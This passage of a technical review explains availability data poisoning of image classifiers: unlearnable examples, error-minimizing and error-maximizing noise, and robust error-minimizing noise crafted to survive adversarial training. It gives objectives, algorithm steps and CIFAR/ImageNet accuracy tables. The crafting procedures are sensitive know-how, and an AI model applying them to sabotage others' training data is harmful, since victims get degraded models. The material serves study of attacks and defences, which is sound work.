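# Data poisons designed to withstand or undermine adversarial training

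## What are these poisons, and why was adversarial training expected to stop them?

Data poisoning means deliberately altering the data used to train a machine learning model. Some poisons have a narrow aim, such as making the model misclassify one chosen photograph, while an availability poison lowers the model's overall performance. To create an availability poison, the poisoner slightly changes many of the training inputs, often all of them, and leaves the labels correct. The altered images look normal to a person, but a model trained on them fails on ordinary images.

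Such poisons can harm companies that train models on pictures scraped from the web, but they can also protect the people in those pictures. *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) proposes noise that people can add to their own photographs before posting them, so that a face recognition system trained on scraped copies learns little about the people shown. Researchers call data protected this way unlearnable examples. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) treats the same sort of alteration as an attack on honest model builders, so "defender" means the data owner in the first paper and the model builder in the second. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) uses clearer terms. The poisoner alters the data and the victim trains on it, regardless of which of them is in the right.

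Adversarial training was originally developed to make a model withstand inputs that someone tampers with after training. In 2021 several groups found that it also undoes availability poisons almost completely, and Tao and colleagues proposed it as a principled defence. Other researchers then built poisons to get past it, but *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) still lists adversarial training among the methods that can weaken unlearnable data.

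### The experiment

Most of the measurements use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. Of these, 50,000 are for training and 10,000 for testing. The model is usually a ResNet-18, an image classifier with 18 layers.

The poisoner adds a perturbation δ to each training image x. The largest absolute entry of δ, called its maximum norm and written ‖δ‖∞, may not exceed the poison budget, which is 8/255 in most papers. This means that each of the 3,072 colour values in an image, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8. The poisoner cannot change anything after releasing the data, and in the usual set-up does not know the victim's architecture, starting weights or training routine. The victim then trains a model from scratch. The attack is judged by the model's clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test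 images that it classifies correctly. Ordinary training on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 gives a ResNet-18 a clean accuracy of 94 to 95%, and random guessing gives 10%.

These experiments poison the whole training set, which is necessary to lower accuracy substantially. When Huang and colleagues poisoned only 80% of it, clean accuracy was 86.85%, slightly above the 84.30% from training on the clean 20% alone. The poisoned images added almost nothing, which may be all their owner wants, but they did not stop the model from learning from the clean ones.

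### Robust and non-robust features

To explain why such small changes matter, most of this literature borrows a vocabulary from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They consider two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and define a feature as any function f from images to numbers, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

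$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0.$$

It is robust if the correlation survives the worst small perturbation from a permitted set Δ:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0.$$

A non-robust feature is useful, but an adversary can flip its correlation with the label. An example is a faint texture that happens to occur more often in cat pictures, whereas the outline of an ear is presumably robust.

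Ilyas and colleagues showed that non-robust features carry real information. They changed each training image slightly, so that an ordinary model classified it as a different class, and then labeled it as that class. To a person, every label in the new set looks wrong. Yet a model trained on this set classified ordinary test images with good accuracy, which it could only have done by using patterns too faint for people to notice. Ordinary training uses any feature that lowers the loss, whether or not the feature is robust.

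Robustness in this sense depends on Δ. A pattern that an adversary can erase with a budget of 8/255 may well survive one of 1/255. This dependence appears in every table of results on these poisons.

### Error-minimizing and error-maximizing noise

Huang and colleagues started from the observation that a model learns from an example only as long as it gets the example wrong to some degree. If noise pushes the loss on an image close to zero, training has nothing left to correct. They computed this error-minimizing noise with a surrogate model, a network that the poisoner trains for the purpose, by solving

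$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon_p} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big],$$

where θ stands for the surrogate's weights, ℓ for the loss and ε_p for the poison budget. Both minimizations pull in the same direction. On CIFAR-10 the procedure trains the surrogate for ten steps, then updates the noise on every image for twenty, and repeats until the surrogate errs on fewer than 1% of the noisy images. A fresh ResNet-18 trained on the result reached 19.93% clean accuracy, against 94.77% without the noise. It had learned to read the label off the noise, and test images contain no noise to read.

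Fowl and colleagues went the opposite way. What a poisoner really wants is to maximize the victim's loss on clean data after the victim has minimized the loss on poisoned data. Solving that directly would mean differentiating through the victim's entire training run, which is out of reach for a neural network. So they replaced it with something much simpler. They trained a surrogate on clean data, froze its weights θ*, and searched for the perturbation that raises its loss the most:

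$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon_p} \; \sum_i \ell\big(f_{\theta^*}(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

These are ordinary adversarial examples with their original labels. At 8/255 they cut the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 94.56% to 6.25%, worse than guessing. Random noise of the same size left it at 90.52%.

Accuracy below the guessing rate means the model has learned something systematic and wrong. In a variant of the poison, Fowl and colleagues pushed every image of one class towards another fixed class, such as dogs towards cats. The victim's model then classified clean cats as dogs, because its training data had contained faint cat features labelled "dog". It fitted the poisoned images almost perfectly (99.99%) but classified only 6.16% of their clean originals correctly. When they relabelled the poisoned images with the classes the surrogate predicted, accuracy on clean test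 data rose to 75.69%. This is strong evidence that the poison works through non-robust features of the wrong class.

Huang and colleagues reported that error-maximizing noise computed separately for each image does not stop a network from learning, but Fowl and colleagues got their most striking result with that kind of noise. Huang and colleagues ran 20 optimization steps, while Fowl and colleagues ran 250 and also allowed for data augmentation, which may explain part of the difference.

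### Adversarial training and its price

Ordinary training minimizes the loss on the training images as they are. Adversarial training minimizes the loss on the worst version of each image within a fixed radius, the training budget ε_t:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon_t} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

Nobody can solve the inner maximization exactly for a deep network, so in practice projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it. PGD computes how the loss changes with each pixel value, moves every value one small step in the direction that raises the loss, clips the total perturbation back into the permitted range, and repeats:

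$$\delta^{(k)} = \Pi_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\Big[\delta^{(k-1)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\, \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta^{(k-1)}), y)\big)\Big].$$

Here α is the step size and Π is the clipping. Huang and colleagues made their noise with the same loop, but with a minus sign in place of the plus, so that it lowers the loss. The poisons and the defence use mostly the same method, but a poisoner fixes the perturbation once, before release, while adversarial training computes a new one against the current model at every step.

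PGD is also used to measure robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after an attack has perturbed them within a stated radius. PGD can miss a perturbation that would have worked, so it can overstate robust accuracy. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, is a stricter test. It runs several different attacks that need no manual tuning, and an image counts as correctly classified only if all of them fail.

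Adversarial training needs several extra gradient computations at each step, and it lowers accuracy on clean data. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, Tao and colleagues measured 94.62% clean accuracy after ordinary training and 85.18% after adversarial training at 8/255. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, Fowl and colleagues cite a drop from 76.13% to 47.91%. "Restored" accuracy can therefore mean either the accuracy that adversarial training reaches on clean data or the higher accuracy that ordinary training would have reached without the poison. Adversarial training was only likely to achieve the first.

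### Why it should work: the features

If a poison acts through non-robust features, a training method that ignores those features should be immune to it. Adversarial training comes close to doing this. Its inner maximization flips any feature that a perturbation of size ε_t can flip, so a model that relied on such a feature would have a higher loss.

Tao and colleagues analysed this in a toy model. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong coordinate centred on y and d weak coordinates centred on ηy, where η is small, and every coordinate has Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. One weak coordinate gives a classifier almost no information about the label, but thousands together give it a good deal. A poisoner with a budget of 2η can shift every weak coordinate's centre from ηy to −ηy, so that it indicates the wrong class, or to 3ηy, so that it looks three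 times as informative as it is.

With σ = 1, η = 0.01 and d = 10,000, the best classifier for the clean data is right 92.1% of the time. On the same clean data, the classifier that performs best on the first poisoned set is right 50.0% of the time, no better than chance, and the one that performs best on the second is right 89.7% of the time.

For linear classifiers in this model, adversarial training with a budget of 2η amounts to subtracting 2η from the apparent strength of every coordinate and ignoring any coordinate with nothing left. The first poison gives the weak coordinates an apparent strength of η in the wrong direction, so they drop out, and the classifier relies on the strong coordinate and reaches 84.1% accuracy. The second poison raises the apparent strength of the weak coordinates from η to 3η. Subtracting 2η returns them to their true strength, so the classifier ends up almost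 identical to the clean one.

The toy model partly assumes its conclusion, because a budget of 2η is far too small to affect the strong coordinate. The argument would not apply to a poison that worked through robust features. Huang and colleagues saw this in 2021 and suggested that future noise should use the features of an adversarially trained surrogate.

### Why it should work: the bound

The other reason for optimism does not mention features at all. Let x be a clean image and x′ = x + δ its poisoned version, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε_p, and let the victim train with a budget ε_t at least as large as ε_p. Then:

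$$\|x - x'\|_\infty = \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon_p \le \epsilon_t, \quad \text{so } x \text{ lies in the ball of radius } \epsilon_t \text{ around } x';$$

$$\ell(f(x),y) \;\le\; \max_{\|z-x'\|_\infty \le \epsilon_t} \ell(f(z),y), \quad \text{and averaging gives} \quad R_{\text{nat}}(f,\mathcal{D}) \le R_{\text{adv}}(f,\widehat{\mathcal{D}}).$$

R_nat is the average loss on the clean distribution D. R_adv is the average worst-case loss on the poisoned distribution D̂, which adversarial training reduces. Tao and colleagues state the result for distributions and for equal budgets. Their proof uses the same symmetry. If the poisoned data lie within ε of the clean data, the clean data lie within ε of the poisoned data. A model that classifies 70% of the poisoned images correctly under every permitted perturbation must therefore classify at least 70% of the clean originals correctly.

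The inequality holds for every classifier and every poison within the budget, including poisons that nobody has invented yet. But it guarantees good clean accuracy only if the victim manages to make the right-hand side small. If a poisoner could keep the adversarial loss on the poisoned data high, the bound would still hold but would no longer guarantee good accuracy. Tao and colleagues also concede that PGD may miss the worst point in the ball, so the loss the victim measures can be lower than the true maximum. They further concede that the victim minimizes the loss on a finite training set, so extending the result to unseen test images relies on generalization, as is usual in machine learning.

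The guarantee no longer holds if ε_t is below ε_p, because the clean image may then lie outside the ball. If ε_t is far above ε_p, the guarantee holds but may be too loose to be useful.

### The early results

In practice, adversarial training did better than the bound guarantees. In *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, Fu, He and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 with both older poisons at 8/255 and varied the training budget. Their error-maximizing noise is a reproduction of Fowl and colleagues' class-targeted poison and was weaker than the original. The figures are clean accuracies in per cent.

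| Training budget | Clean data | Error-minimizing noise | Error-maximizing noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 94.66 | 13.20 | 22.51 |
| 1/255 | 93.74 | 22.08 | 92.16 |
| 2/255 | 92.37 | 71.43 | 90.53 |
| 3/255 | 90.90 | 87.71 | 89.55 |
| 4/255 | 89.51 | 88.62 | 88.02 |

With a training budget of 4/255, half the poison's budget, error-minimizing noise lowers the victim's accuracy by less than one percentage point relative to adversarial training on clean data. The bound gives no guarantee at this training budget. Error-maximizing noise loses most of its effect at an even smaller budget, 1/255. Error-minimizing noise also fails at 1/255 on CIFAR-100, a version of the data set with a hundred classes, where adversarial training raises clean accuracy from 1.60% to 71.47%, compared with 71.90% for clean data.

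Fu and colleagues traced the failure to the training loss. Error-minimizing noise keeps the loss low as long as the poisoned image is left unchanged. When the inner maximization of adversarial training perturbs the image, the loss rises again. At larger training budgets, the loss curve matches the one for clean data, so the model has as much to learn as it would from clean images. Their remedy, robust error-minimizing noise, keeps the loss low even after an adversary perturbs the poisoned image, but it relies on the poison budget being larger than the victim's training budget.

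Other measurements from 2021 agree. Tao and colleagues tested six poisons with perturbations of up to 8/255 and used the same radius for adversarial training. Ordinary training gave clean accuracies between 9.40% and 61.35%, while adversarial training gave between 82.84% and 86.74%, compared with 85.18% on clean data. Training with random noise within the same radius barely helped, so the defence depends on searching for the worst perturbation, not just on blurring the data. Fowl and colleagues acknowledged that adversarial training restored their own victim model to 83.01%, while Mixup, Cutout, Gaussian smoothing and three other defences all left it below 25%. Adversarial training also restored accuracy to about 85% against Huang and colleagues' poison. When they tripled the noise to 24/255, which is clearly visible, and kept the training radius at 8/255, clean accuracy still reached 79%.

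### What "a general answer" could mean

Adversarial training gained part of its reputation as a general remedy from work on other poisons. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) adapted it to targeted poisons, which make a model misclassify one chosen test image, and to backdoors, which make it misclassify any image with a trigger pattern. Their procedure uses a known poisoning method to create new poisons within each training batch, then trains the model to classify both the poisoned images and the images they target correctly. One strong targeted attack succeeded in 90% of trials against undefended models and in none of 20 against defended ones. They called the strategy "a general paradigm for defending against data tampering attacks" and believed it could extend to future attacks. However, they did not test availability poisons, and referred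 readers to Tao and colleagues for those. Their defender, too, has to choose a perturbation bound in advance.

The claim that adversarial training is a general defense against availability poisons can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the others.

The most modest version of the claim is that adversarial training restores clean accuracy. All the figures above are relevant to this claim, and they establish it for the poisons of 2021 if the baseline is adversarial training on clean data. A victim who never cared about robustness still gets accuracy several points lower than ordinary training on clean images would have given.

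Most people use adversarial training to get robust accuracy, so a more demanding version of the expectation is that training on poisoned data still delivers it. The early papers give almost no evidence on this. Fu and colleagues measured only accuracy on clean test images. Tao and colleagues measured robust accuracy in one side experiment, on photographs of house numbers, found that different poisons affected it differently, and recommended further study. Their bound does not guarantee robust accuracy either, because the ball around the poisoned image contains the clean image but not all of the clean image's surroundings, where a test-time attacker operates. An early sign of trouble came from one of their six poisons, hypocritical perturbations, which make each image easier for a surrogate trained on clean data to classify. After adversarial training, this poison produced higher clean accuracy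 than clean data did, 86.74% against 85.18%. Stability attacks, which aim to lower robust accuracy, later grew out of this kind of perturbation.

The boldest version adds that the victim gets both kinds of accuracy without knowing the poison or its budget. For clean accuracy, the bound covers any kind of poison but still requires ε_t ≥ ε_p, and a victim who scrapes images doesn't know ε_p. Tao and colleagues tested what happens when the victim has to guess, using a poison budget of 0.5 measured by Euclidean length. The best training budget was about 0.1 for one poison, 0.25 for two others and 0.4 for another two. A budget that was too small failed to undo the poison, while one that was too large slightly reduced accuracy. A victim with some trusted clean images can find the right budget by trial and error. Geiping and colleagues consider this a natural advantage of defenders against availability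 poisons, who can measure the performance they are missing. But defenders normally measure clean accuracy, so a victim whose model has lost only its robustness won't notice until they or someone else attacks it.

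## How does robust error-minimizing noise work, and how far does it lower accuracy?

Fu and colleagues' robust error-minimizing noise (REM) minimizes the loss on an image after an attack has perturbed it, rather than the loss on the image as released. In 2022, they presented it as the first method that could stop a model from learning through adversarial training.

Ordinary error-minimizing noise is a feature that predicts the label very well but stops doing so under a small perturbation. Robust error-minimizing noise (REM) has to keep predicting the label under perturbations up to a size that the poisoner picks in advance.

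### The objective

That size is the crafting radius, written ε_c here. It is the poisoner's guess at how far the victim will perturb the images, and it need not equal the victim's actual training budget ε_t. Fu and colleagues use one symbol for both, which makes their tables easy to misread. With separate symbols, the poisoner trains the surrogate by solving

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon_p} \; \max_{\|v_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon_c} \; \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i+v_i),\, y_i\big).$$

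For given surrogate weights θ and noise δ, the innermost maximization finds the perturbation v that most raises the loss on the poisoned image. The middle minimization finds the noise that makes this worst-case loss as low as possible, and the outermost minimization adjusts the weights to lower that loss further. Setting ε_c to zero gives the ordinary error-minimizing objective of Huang and colleagues.

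The attack comes after the noise, so the noise cannot rely on any pattern that a perturbation of size ε_c could wipe out.

This objective turned out not to be enough. Victims usually augment their data, meaning that they alter each image at random every time the model sees it. On CIFAR-10, Fu and colleagues flip the image at random, pad it by four pixels on each side and crop it back to 32 by 32, so the noise lands in a slightly different place each time. To make the noise withstand this, they borrowed expectation over transformation (EOT), a technique that other researchers had developed for adversarial examples. It averages the loss over random transformations t from a distribution T, which in this case is the victim's own augmentation:

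$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon_p} \; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\max_{\|v_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon_c} \ell\big(f_\theta(t(x_i+\delta_i)+v_i),\, y_i\big)\Big].$$

A single δ has to work for every crop and flip, while the attack finds a new v for each one. The loss applies the crop or flip before the attack, in the same order as the victim's training routine.

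### The algorithm

Nobody can solve three nested problems like these exactly, so the algorithm alternates between them. The CIFAR-10 example in Fu and colleagues' published code uses a poison budget of 8/255, a crafting radius of 4/255 and a ResNet-18 surrogate. It repeats the following steps 5,000 times, each on a batch of 128 images.

1. Start with random noise on every image in the batch.
2. Draw five random transformations and apply each of them to the poisoned images. On each of the five versions, run PGD for ten steps of 0.8/255 to find the perturbation of at most 4/255 that raises the surrogate's loss the most.
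3. At each of the five attacked versions, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the noise. Average the five gradients.
4. Move every entry of the noise by 1.6/255 in the direction that lowers the loss, then clip the noise to 8/255. Go back to step 2 until the noise has moved ten times.
5. Draw a fresh transformation, attack the transformed images once more, and update the surrogate's weights to lower the loss on the attacked images.

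After the last round, the poisoner freezes the surrogate and solves the two inner problems again for every training image to produce the noise released with the data.

Step 3 involves an approximation. Changing the noise affects the loss directly, but it also affects which perturbation the attack will find. To account for the second effect, the poisoner would have to differentiate through all ten steps of PGD. Fu and colleagues instead take the perturbation v* that PGD has found, hold it fixed, and differentiate only the direct effect:

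$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \delta}\max_{\|v\|_\infty \le \epsilon_c}\ell\big(f_\theta(t(x+\delta)+v),y\big) \;\approx\; \frac{\partial}{\partial \delta}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(t(x+\delta)+v^*),y\big).$$

By a standard result in optimization, the two sides are equal if the loss is smooth and v* is the only true maximum. PGD may fail to find the maximum, so in practice this is an estimate.

In step 5 the surrogate trains on attacked images, so it is itself adversarially trained, but on poisoned data. Later work disputes whether the noise's resistance comes from this surrogate or from the attack in step 2. That attack also makes the method slow, because it needs 500 gradient computations per batch (ten moves of the noise, five transformations, ten steps of PGD). *Stable Unlearnable Example* (2023) proposed a faster successor that replaces the attack with random perturbations.

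### Why the poison budget has to exceed the crafting radius

Suppose the poisoner sets the crafting radius at least as large as the poison budget. Whatever noise δ the poisoner picks, the perturbation v = −δ is then small enough for the attack to use, and it removes the noise completely. The attack may find something even worse, so

$$\max_{\|v\|_\infty \le \epsilon_c}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta+v),y\big) \;\ge\; \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta-\delta),y\big) \;=\; \ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big) \quad \text{whenever } \epsilon_p \le \epsilon_c.$$

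This is true for every δ, including the best one. The loss after the attack can never fall below the loss on the clean image, so the noise cannot push the loss towards zero as intended. Fu and colleagues concluded that the poison budget must be larger than the crafting radius. Tao and colleagues used the same symmetry to derive their bound, but their aim was to reassure the victim.

The argument also gives a limit for the case where the poison budget is larger. The attack can then cancel only part of the noise. If it uses v = −(ε_c/ε_p)δ, what remains of the noise has a maximum norm of at most ε_p − ε_c, and therefore

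$$\max_{\|v\|_\infty \le \epsilon_c}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta+v),y\big) \;\ge\; \min_{\|u\|_\infty \le \epsilon_p-\epsilon_c}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+u),y\big).$$

With a poison budget of 8/255 and a crafting radius of 4/255, REM cannot bring the attacked loss on a given surrogate below the loss that ordinary error-minimizing noise of 4/255 would achieve without an attack. A larger crafting radius leaves the poisoner a smaller effective noise budget.

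Fu and colleagues read the first inequality as showing that noise with ε_p ≤ ε_c could not suppress any learnable information, even in ordinary training. The inequality doesn't show this, because ordinary training minimizes the loss on x + δ with no adversarial perturbation added, and the inequality allows that loss to be very low.

A more serious limitation is that both sides of the inequality use the same weights θ, while the poison can influence which model the victim ends up with. Suppose the budgets are equal and, with invented numbers, model A has a loss of 0.2 on clean images and an adversarial loss of 1.5 on poisoned ones, while model B has losses of 0.9 and 1.0. Both models satisfy the inequality, since neither has an adversarial loss below its clean loss. But a victim who minimizes the adversarial loss will prefer model B, which is much worse on clean images.

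So the cancellation argument shows only that a poison can't make the adversarial loss vanish when the training and poison budgets are equal. Noise that keeps the loss high might still steer the victim towards a bad model. In their survey, Li and colleagues describe a traditional consensus that a poison can hardly harm adversarial training once the training budget reaches the poison budget, and they name entangled-feature poisons as a challenge to it.

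### Clean accuracy at a poison budget of 8/255

In the main experiment, Fu and colleagues poisoned all the training data in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the first hundred classes of ImageNet, using a crafting radius of 4/255. They then trained ResNet-18 models on the poisoned data with training budgets from 0 to 4/255. The figures are clean accuracies in per cent.

| Training budget | CIFAR-10, clean data | CIFAR-10, REM | CIFAR-100, clean data | CIFAR-100, REM | ImageNet subset, clean data | ImageNet subset, REM |
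|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 94.66 | 27.09 | 76.27 | 10.14 | 80.66 | 13.74 |
| 1/255 | 93.74 | 28.21 | 71.90 | 11.99 | 76.20 | 21.58 |
| 2/255 | 92.37 | 30.69 | 68.91 | 14.15 | 72.52 | 29.40 |
| 3/255 | 90.90 | 35.80 | 66.45 | 17.74 | 69.68 | 35.76 |
| 4/255 | 89.51 | 48.16 | 64.50 | 27.10 | 66.62 | 41.66 |

When the victim model trains adversarially with a budget of 4/255, ordinary error-minimizing noise leaves its CIFAR-10 test accuracy at 88.62%. REM lowers it to 48.16%, about 41 points below adversarial training on clean data. The gap is 37 points on CIFAR-100 and 25 on the ImageNet subset. Training loss on REM data stayed low under both ordinary and adversarial training, which fits the intended mechanism. The model learns to fit the poisoned images even when adversarial perturbations are added during training, and then performs poorly on test images without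 the noise.

These effects are large, but the data are still somewhat useful, since guessing would give only 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 1% on the other two sets. Accuracy also rises as the training budget grows, and the largest increase on CIFAR-10, 12 points, comes at the last step of the table.

When the victim trains in the ordinary way, plain error-minimizing noise lowers accuracy more than robust error-minimizing noise (REM) with a crafting radius of 4/255. It reduces accuracy to 13.20% on CIFAR-10, 1.60% on CIFAR-100 and 1.26% on the ImageNet subset, which is lower than with REM on all three. A data owner who expects ordinary training therefore has no reason to prefer REM to the older noise.

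The largest training budget in the table is 4/255, half the poison budget. Tao and colleagues had defended against poisons of 8/255 by training at 8/255, and their bound applies only when the training budget is at least the poison budget. The table therefore does not test REM against their defence, and the two sets of results do not contradict each other. Zhu, Miao and colleagues later tried larger training budgets in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) and found that REM had lost nearly all its effect by 8/255. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2026) still describes adversarial training as "defeated" by REM, without mentioning budgets.

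Fu and colleagues measured only clean accuracy, so their tables also don't show how robust these models are. In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) criticized earlier work in general for paying little attention to robustness.

### Choosing the crafting radius

The poisoner has to fix the crafting radius before releasing the data, without knowing the victim's training budget. Fu and colleagues tried several values. These are the clean accuracies on CIFAR-10, again with a poison budget of 8/255:

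| Training budget | Crafting radius 0 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 15.18 | 13.05 | 20.60 | 20.67 | 27.09 |
| 1/255 | 27.20 | 14.28 | 22.60 | 25.11 | 28.21 |
| 2/255 | 75.42 | 29.78 | 25.41 | 27.29 | 30.69 |
| 3/255 | 88.08 | 73.08 | 46.18 | 30.85 | 35.80 |
| 4/255 | 89.15 | 86.34 | 75.14 | 47.51 | 48.16 |

The noise works well when the victim's training budget is at or below the crafting radius, but it fails quickly beyond that. With a crafting radius of 1/255, accuracy is 14.28% at a training budget of 1/255, 29.78% at 2/255 and 73.08% at 3/255. A poisoner who underestimates the training budget loses most of the protection, whereas overestimating it weakens the noise by only a few points of accuracy against milder training.

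Fu and colleagues recommend a crafting radius of half the poison budget because it protects most consistently across training budgets. This is a rule of thumb from experiments, since the cancellation argument requires only that the crafting radius be smaller than the poison budget. On CIFAR-10 and the ImageNet subset, a radius of 3/255 protects better than the recommended 4/255 in every row of the table. The case for 4/255 comes from CIFAR-100, where, at a training budget of 4/255, accuracy is 27.10% with a crafting radius of 4/255 and 41.43% with 3/255.

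### Without the random transformations

Neither EOT nor the inner attack is enough on its own to make the noise resist adversarial training. The column for a crafting radius of 0 tests EOT's random transformations without the inner attack. At a training budget of 4/255, the victim reached 89.15% accuracy, close to the 89.51% it reached on clean data. Fu and colleagues also tested the inner attack without EOT, at a crafting radius of 4/255. At the same training budget, the victim reached 89.41%, compared with 48.16% when EOT was included. On CIFAR-100, it reached 63.79% without EOT and 27.10% with it.

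At a training budget of 2/255, REM without EOT is even weaker than ordinary error-minimizing noise. The CIFAR-10 victim model keeps 91.76% accuracy under REM without EOT, compared with 71.43% under error-minimizing noise.

Under ordinary training, noise made without EOT lowers accuracy to 18.55%, further than the full method, which lowers it to 27.09%. This contradicts Fu and colleagues' conclusion that noise without EOT has no protective effect. The victim flips and crops its images in ordinary training too, so augmentation defeats the noise only when combined with adversarial training. Fu and colleagues do not explain why.

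### Victims that differ from the surrogate

To test whether the noise also works on other networks, Fu and colleagues computed it with a ResNet-18 and trained five architectures on data containing it, all with a training budget of 4/255. *Re-thinking Data Availability Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks* (2024) repeated the experiment with three random seeds. One seed gave almost exactly the original figures, and the table shows clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, for the other two.

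| Victim | Clean data | REM, original result | REM, second seed | REM, third seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 87.51 | 65.23 | 49.45 | 53.60 |
| ResNet-18 | 89.51 | 48.16 | 42.31 | 47.42 |
| ResNet-50 | 89.79 | 40.65 | 39.12 | 43.37 |
| DenseNet-121 | 83.27 | 81.48 | 64.65 | 68.01 |
| Wide ResNet-34-10 | 91.21 | 48.39 | 42.27 | 48.71 |

In the original result, the noise transfers well to the other two residual networks, less well to VGG-16, and hardly at all to DenseNet-121, whose accuracy drops by less than two points. Fu and colleagues suspected that this was partly due to DenseNet-121 itself, because it does worse than the other networks under adversarial training even on clean data. They left the question to future work.

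The repeats suggest that chance played a large part. With the other two seeds, DenseNet-121's accuracy falls to 64.65% and 68.01%, so it is still the hardest of the five networks to poison, but it is not immune. Because results can differ by more than 15 points between seeds, small differences elsewhere in these tables deserve little weight, including the advantage of a crafting radius of 3/255 over 4/255 on CIFAR-10.

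The failure looks better supported on CIFAR-100, where REM noise did not lower DenseNet-121's accuracy. The network reaches 53.73% on clean data, compared with 54.48% on REM data in the original experiment and between 54.62% and 56.63% in the three repeats.

### When only part of the data is poisoned

People who protect their own photographs have no control over the rest of the training set. To simulate this, Fu and colleagues poisoned a random share of CIFAR-10 and compared a model trained on the whole set with one trained only on the clean images. If both reach the same accuracy, the first model gained nothing from the poisoned images.

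At a training budget of 2/255, the noise passes this test. With 80% of the images poisoned, a model trained on the full dataset reached 82.98% accuracy, and one trained on only the clean 20% reached 83.37%. With 40% or 60% poisoned, the two accuracies differed by about 0.2 points or less. Ordinary error-minimizing noise fails the test, because adding the poisoned 80% raised accuracy from 83.37% to 91.14%.

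REM also fails when the adversarial training budget is 4/255. With 80% of the data poisoned, training on the full set gave 88.09% accuracy, compared with 79.41% for training on the clean fifth alone. Entirely clean data gives 89.51%, so the poisoned images were almost as useful for training as the originals would have been. On CIFAR-100, adding the poisoned 80% raised accuracy from 44.79% to 63.05%, close to the 64.50% for clean data.

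This is a much worse result for the data owner than the 48.16% in the main table, and the only change is that one image in five is now clean. A likely explanation is that a victim model trained only on poisoned images can fit them by using the noise, whereas clean images force it to learn what the objects look like. Once it has learned that, a training radius of 4/255 disturbs the noise enough for the model to use the real content of the poisoned images too. Fu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they wrote that at the larger radius "the protection becomes worthless". They advised making the poison budget larger relative to the radius that the victim is expected to use.

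### A poison budget of 16/255

In their appendix, Fu and colleagues followed that advice and doubled everything, using a poison budget of 16/255, a crafting radius of 8/255 and training budgets up to 8/255. At the largest training budget, the victim model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 36.37%, compared with 84.79% when it was trained on clean data. The corresponding figures were 23.29% and 58.27% on CIFAR-100, and 26.64% and 53.12% on the ImageNet subset. Training at 8/255, the radius that Tao and colleagues used, therefore does not protect against a poisoner who changes each colour value by up to 16 steps out of 255. Again, no training budget in the experiment exceeds half the poison budget.

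On CIFAR-10, a good part of the drop in accuracy comes from the size of the noise. At a training budget of 8/255, ordinary error-minimizing noise of 16/255 lowers the victim's accuracy to 64.71%, which accounts for about 20 of the 48 points lost under REM. On CIFAR-100, ordinary error-minimizing noise has almost no effect at that training budget (accuracy is 56.66%), so nearly all of the loss is due to the REM method.

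The ratio between the two budgets predicts the CIFAR-10 results fairly well. When the training budget is a quarter of the poison budget, accuracy is 30.69% for noise of 8/255 and 28.31% for noise of 16/255. When it is half the poison budget, the figures are 48.16% and 36.37%.

The stronger noise is still weak when only part of the training set is poisoned. With 80% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and an adversarial training budget of 8/255, the victim reached 80.05% accuracy, compared with 73.21% when trained on the clean images alone. DenseNet-121's accuracy did fall this time, from 75.75% to 58.70%.

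A victim can also blur the images before adversarial training. Fu and colleagues tested this against a poison budget of 16/255, using three filters that replace each pixel with an average or median of the 3 by 3 block around it. With the plain average and a training budget of 8/255, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 36.37% to 68.70%, close to the 74.74% that the same treatment gives on clean images. With a training budget of 2/255, blurring made little difference, and accuracy stayed at 28.60%.

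In the last variation, the victim limits the Euclidean length of its perturbations instead of their largest entry. With a training budget of 100/255, the noise lowers CIFAR-10 accuracy to 62.76%, from 89.91% on clean data. Fu and colleagues again give the poison budget as 16/255. Noise that uses the full budget in all 3,072 colour values has a Euclidean length of about 887/255, roughly nine times the victim's radius. The victim's perturbations are far too short to cancel such noise, but they still undo more than half of its effect.

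## Does the noise survive because of the surrogate or because of the noise itself?

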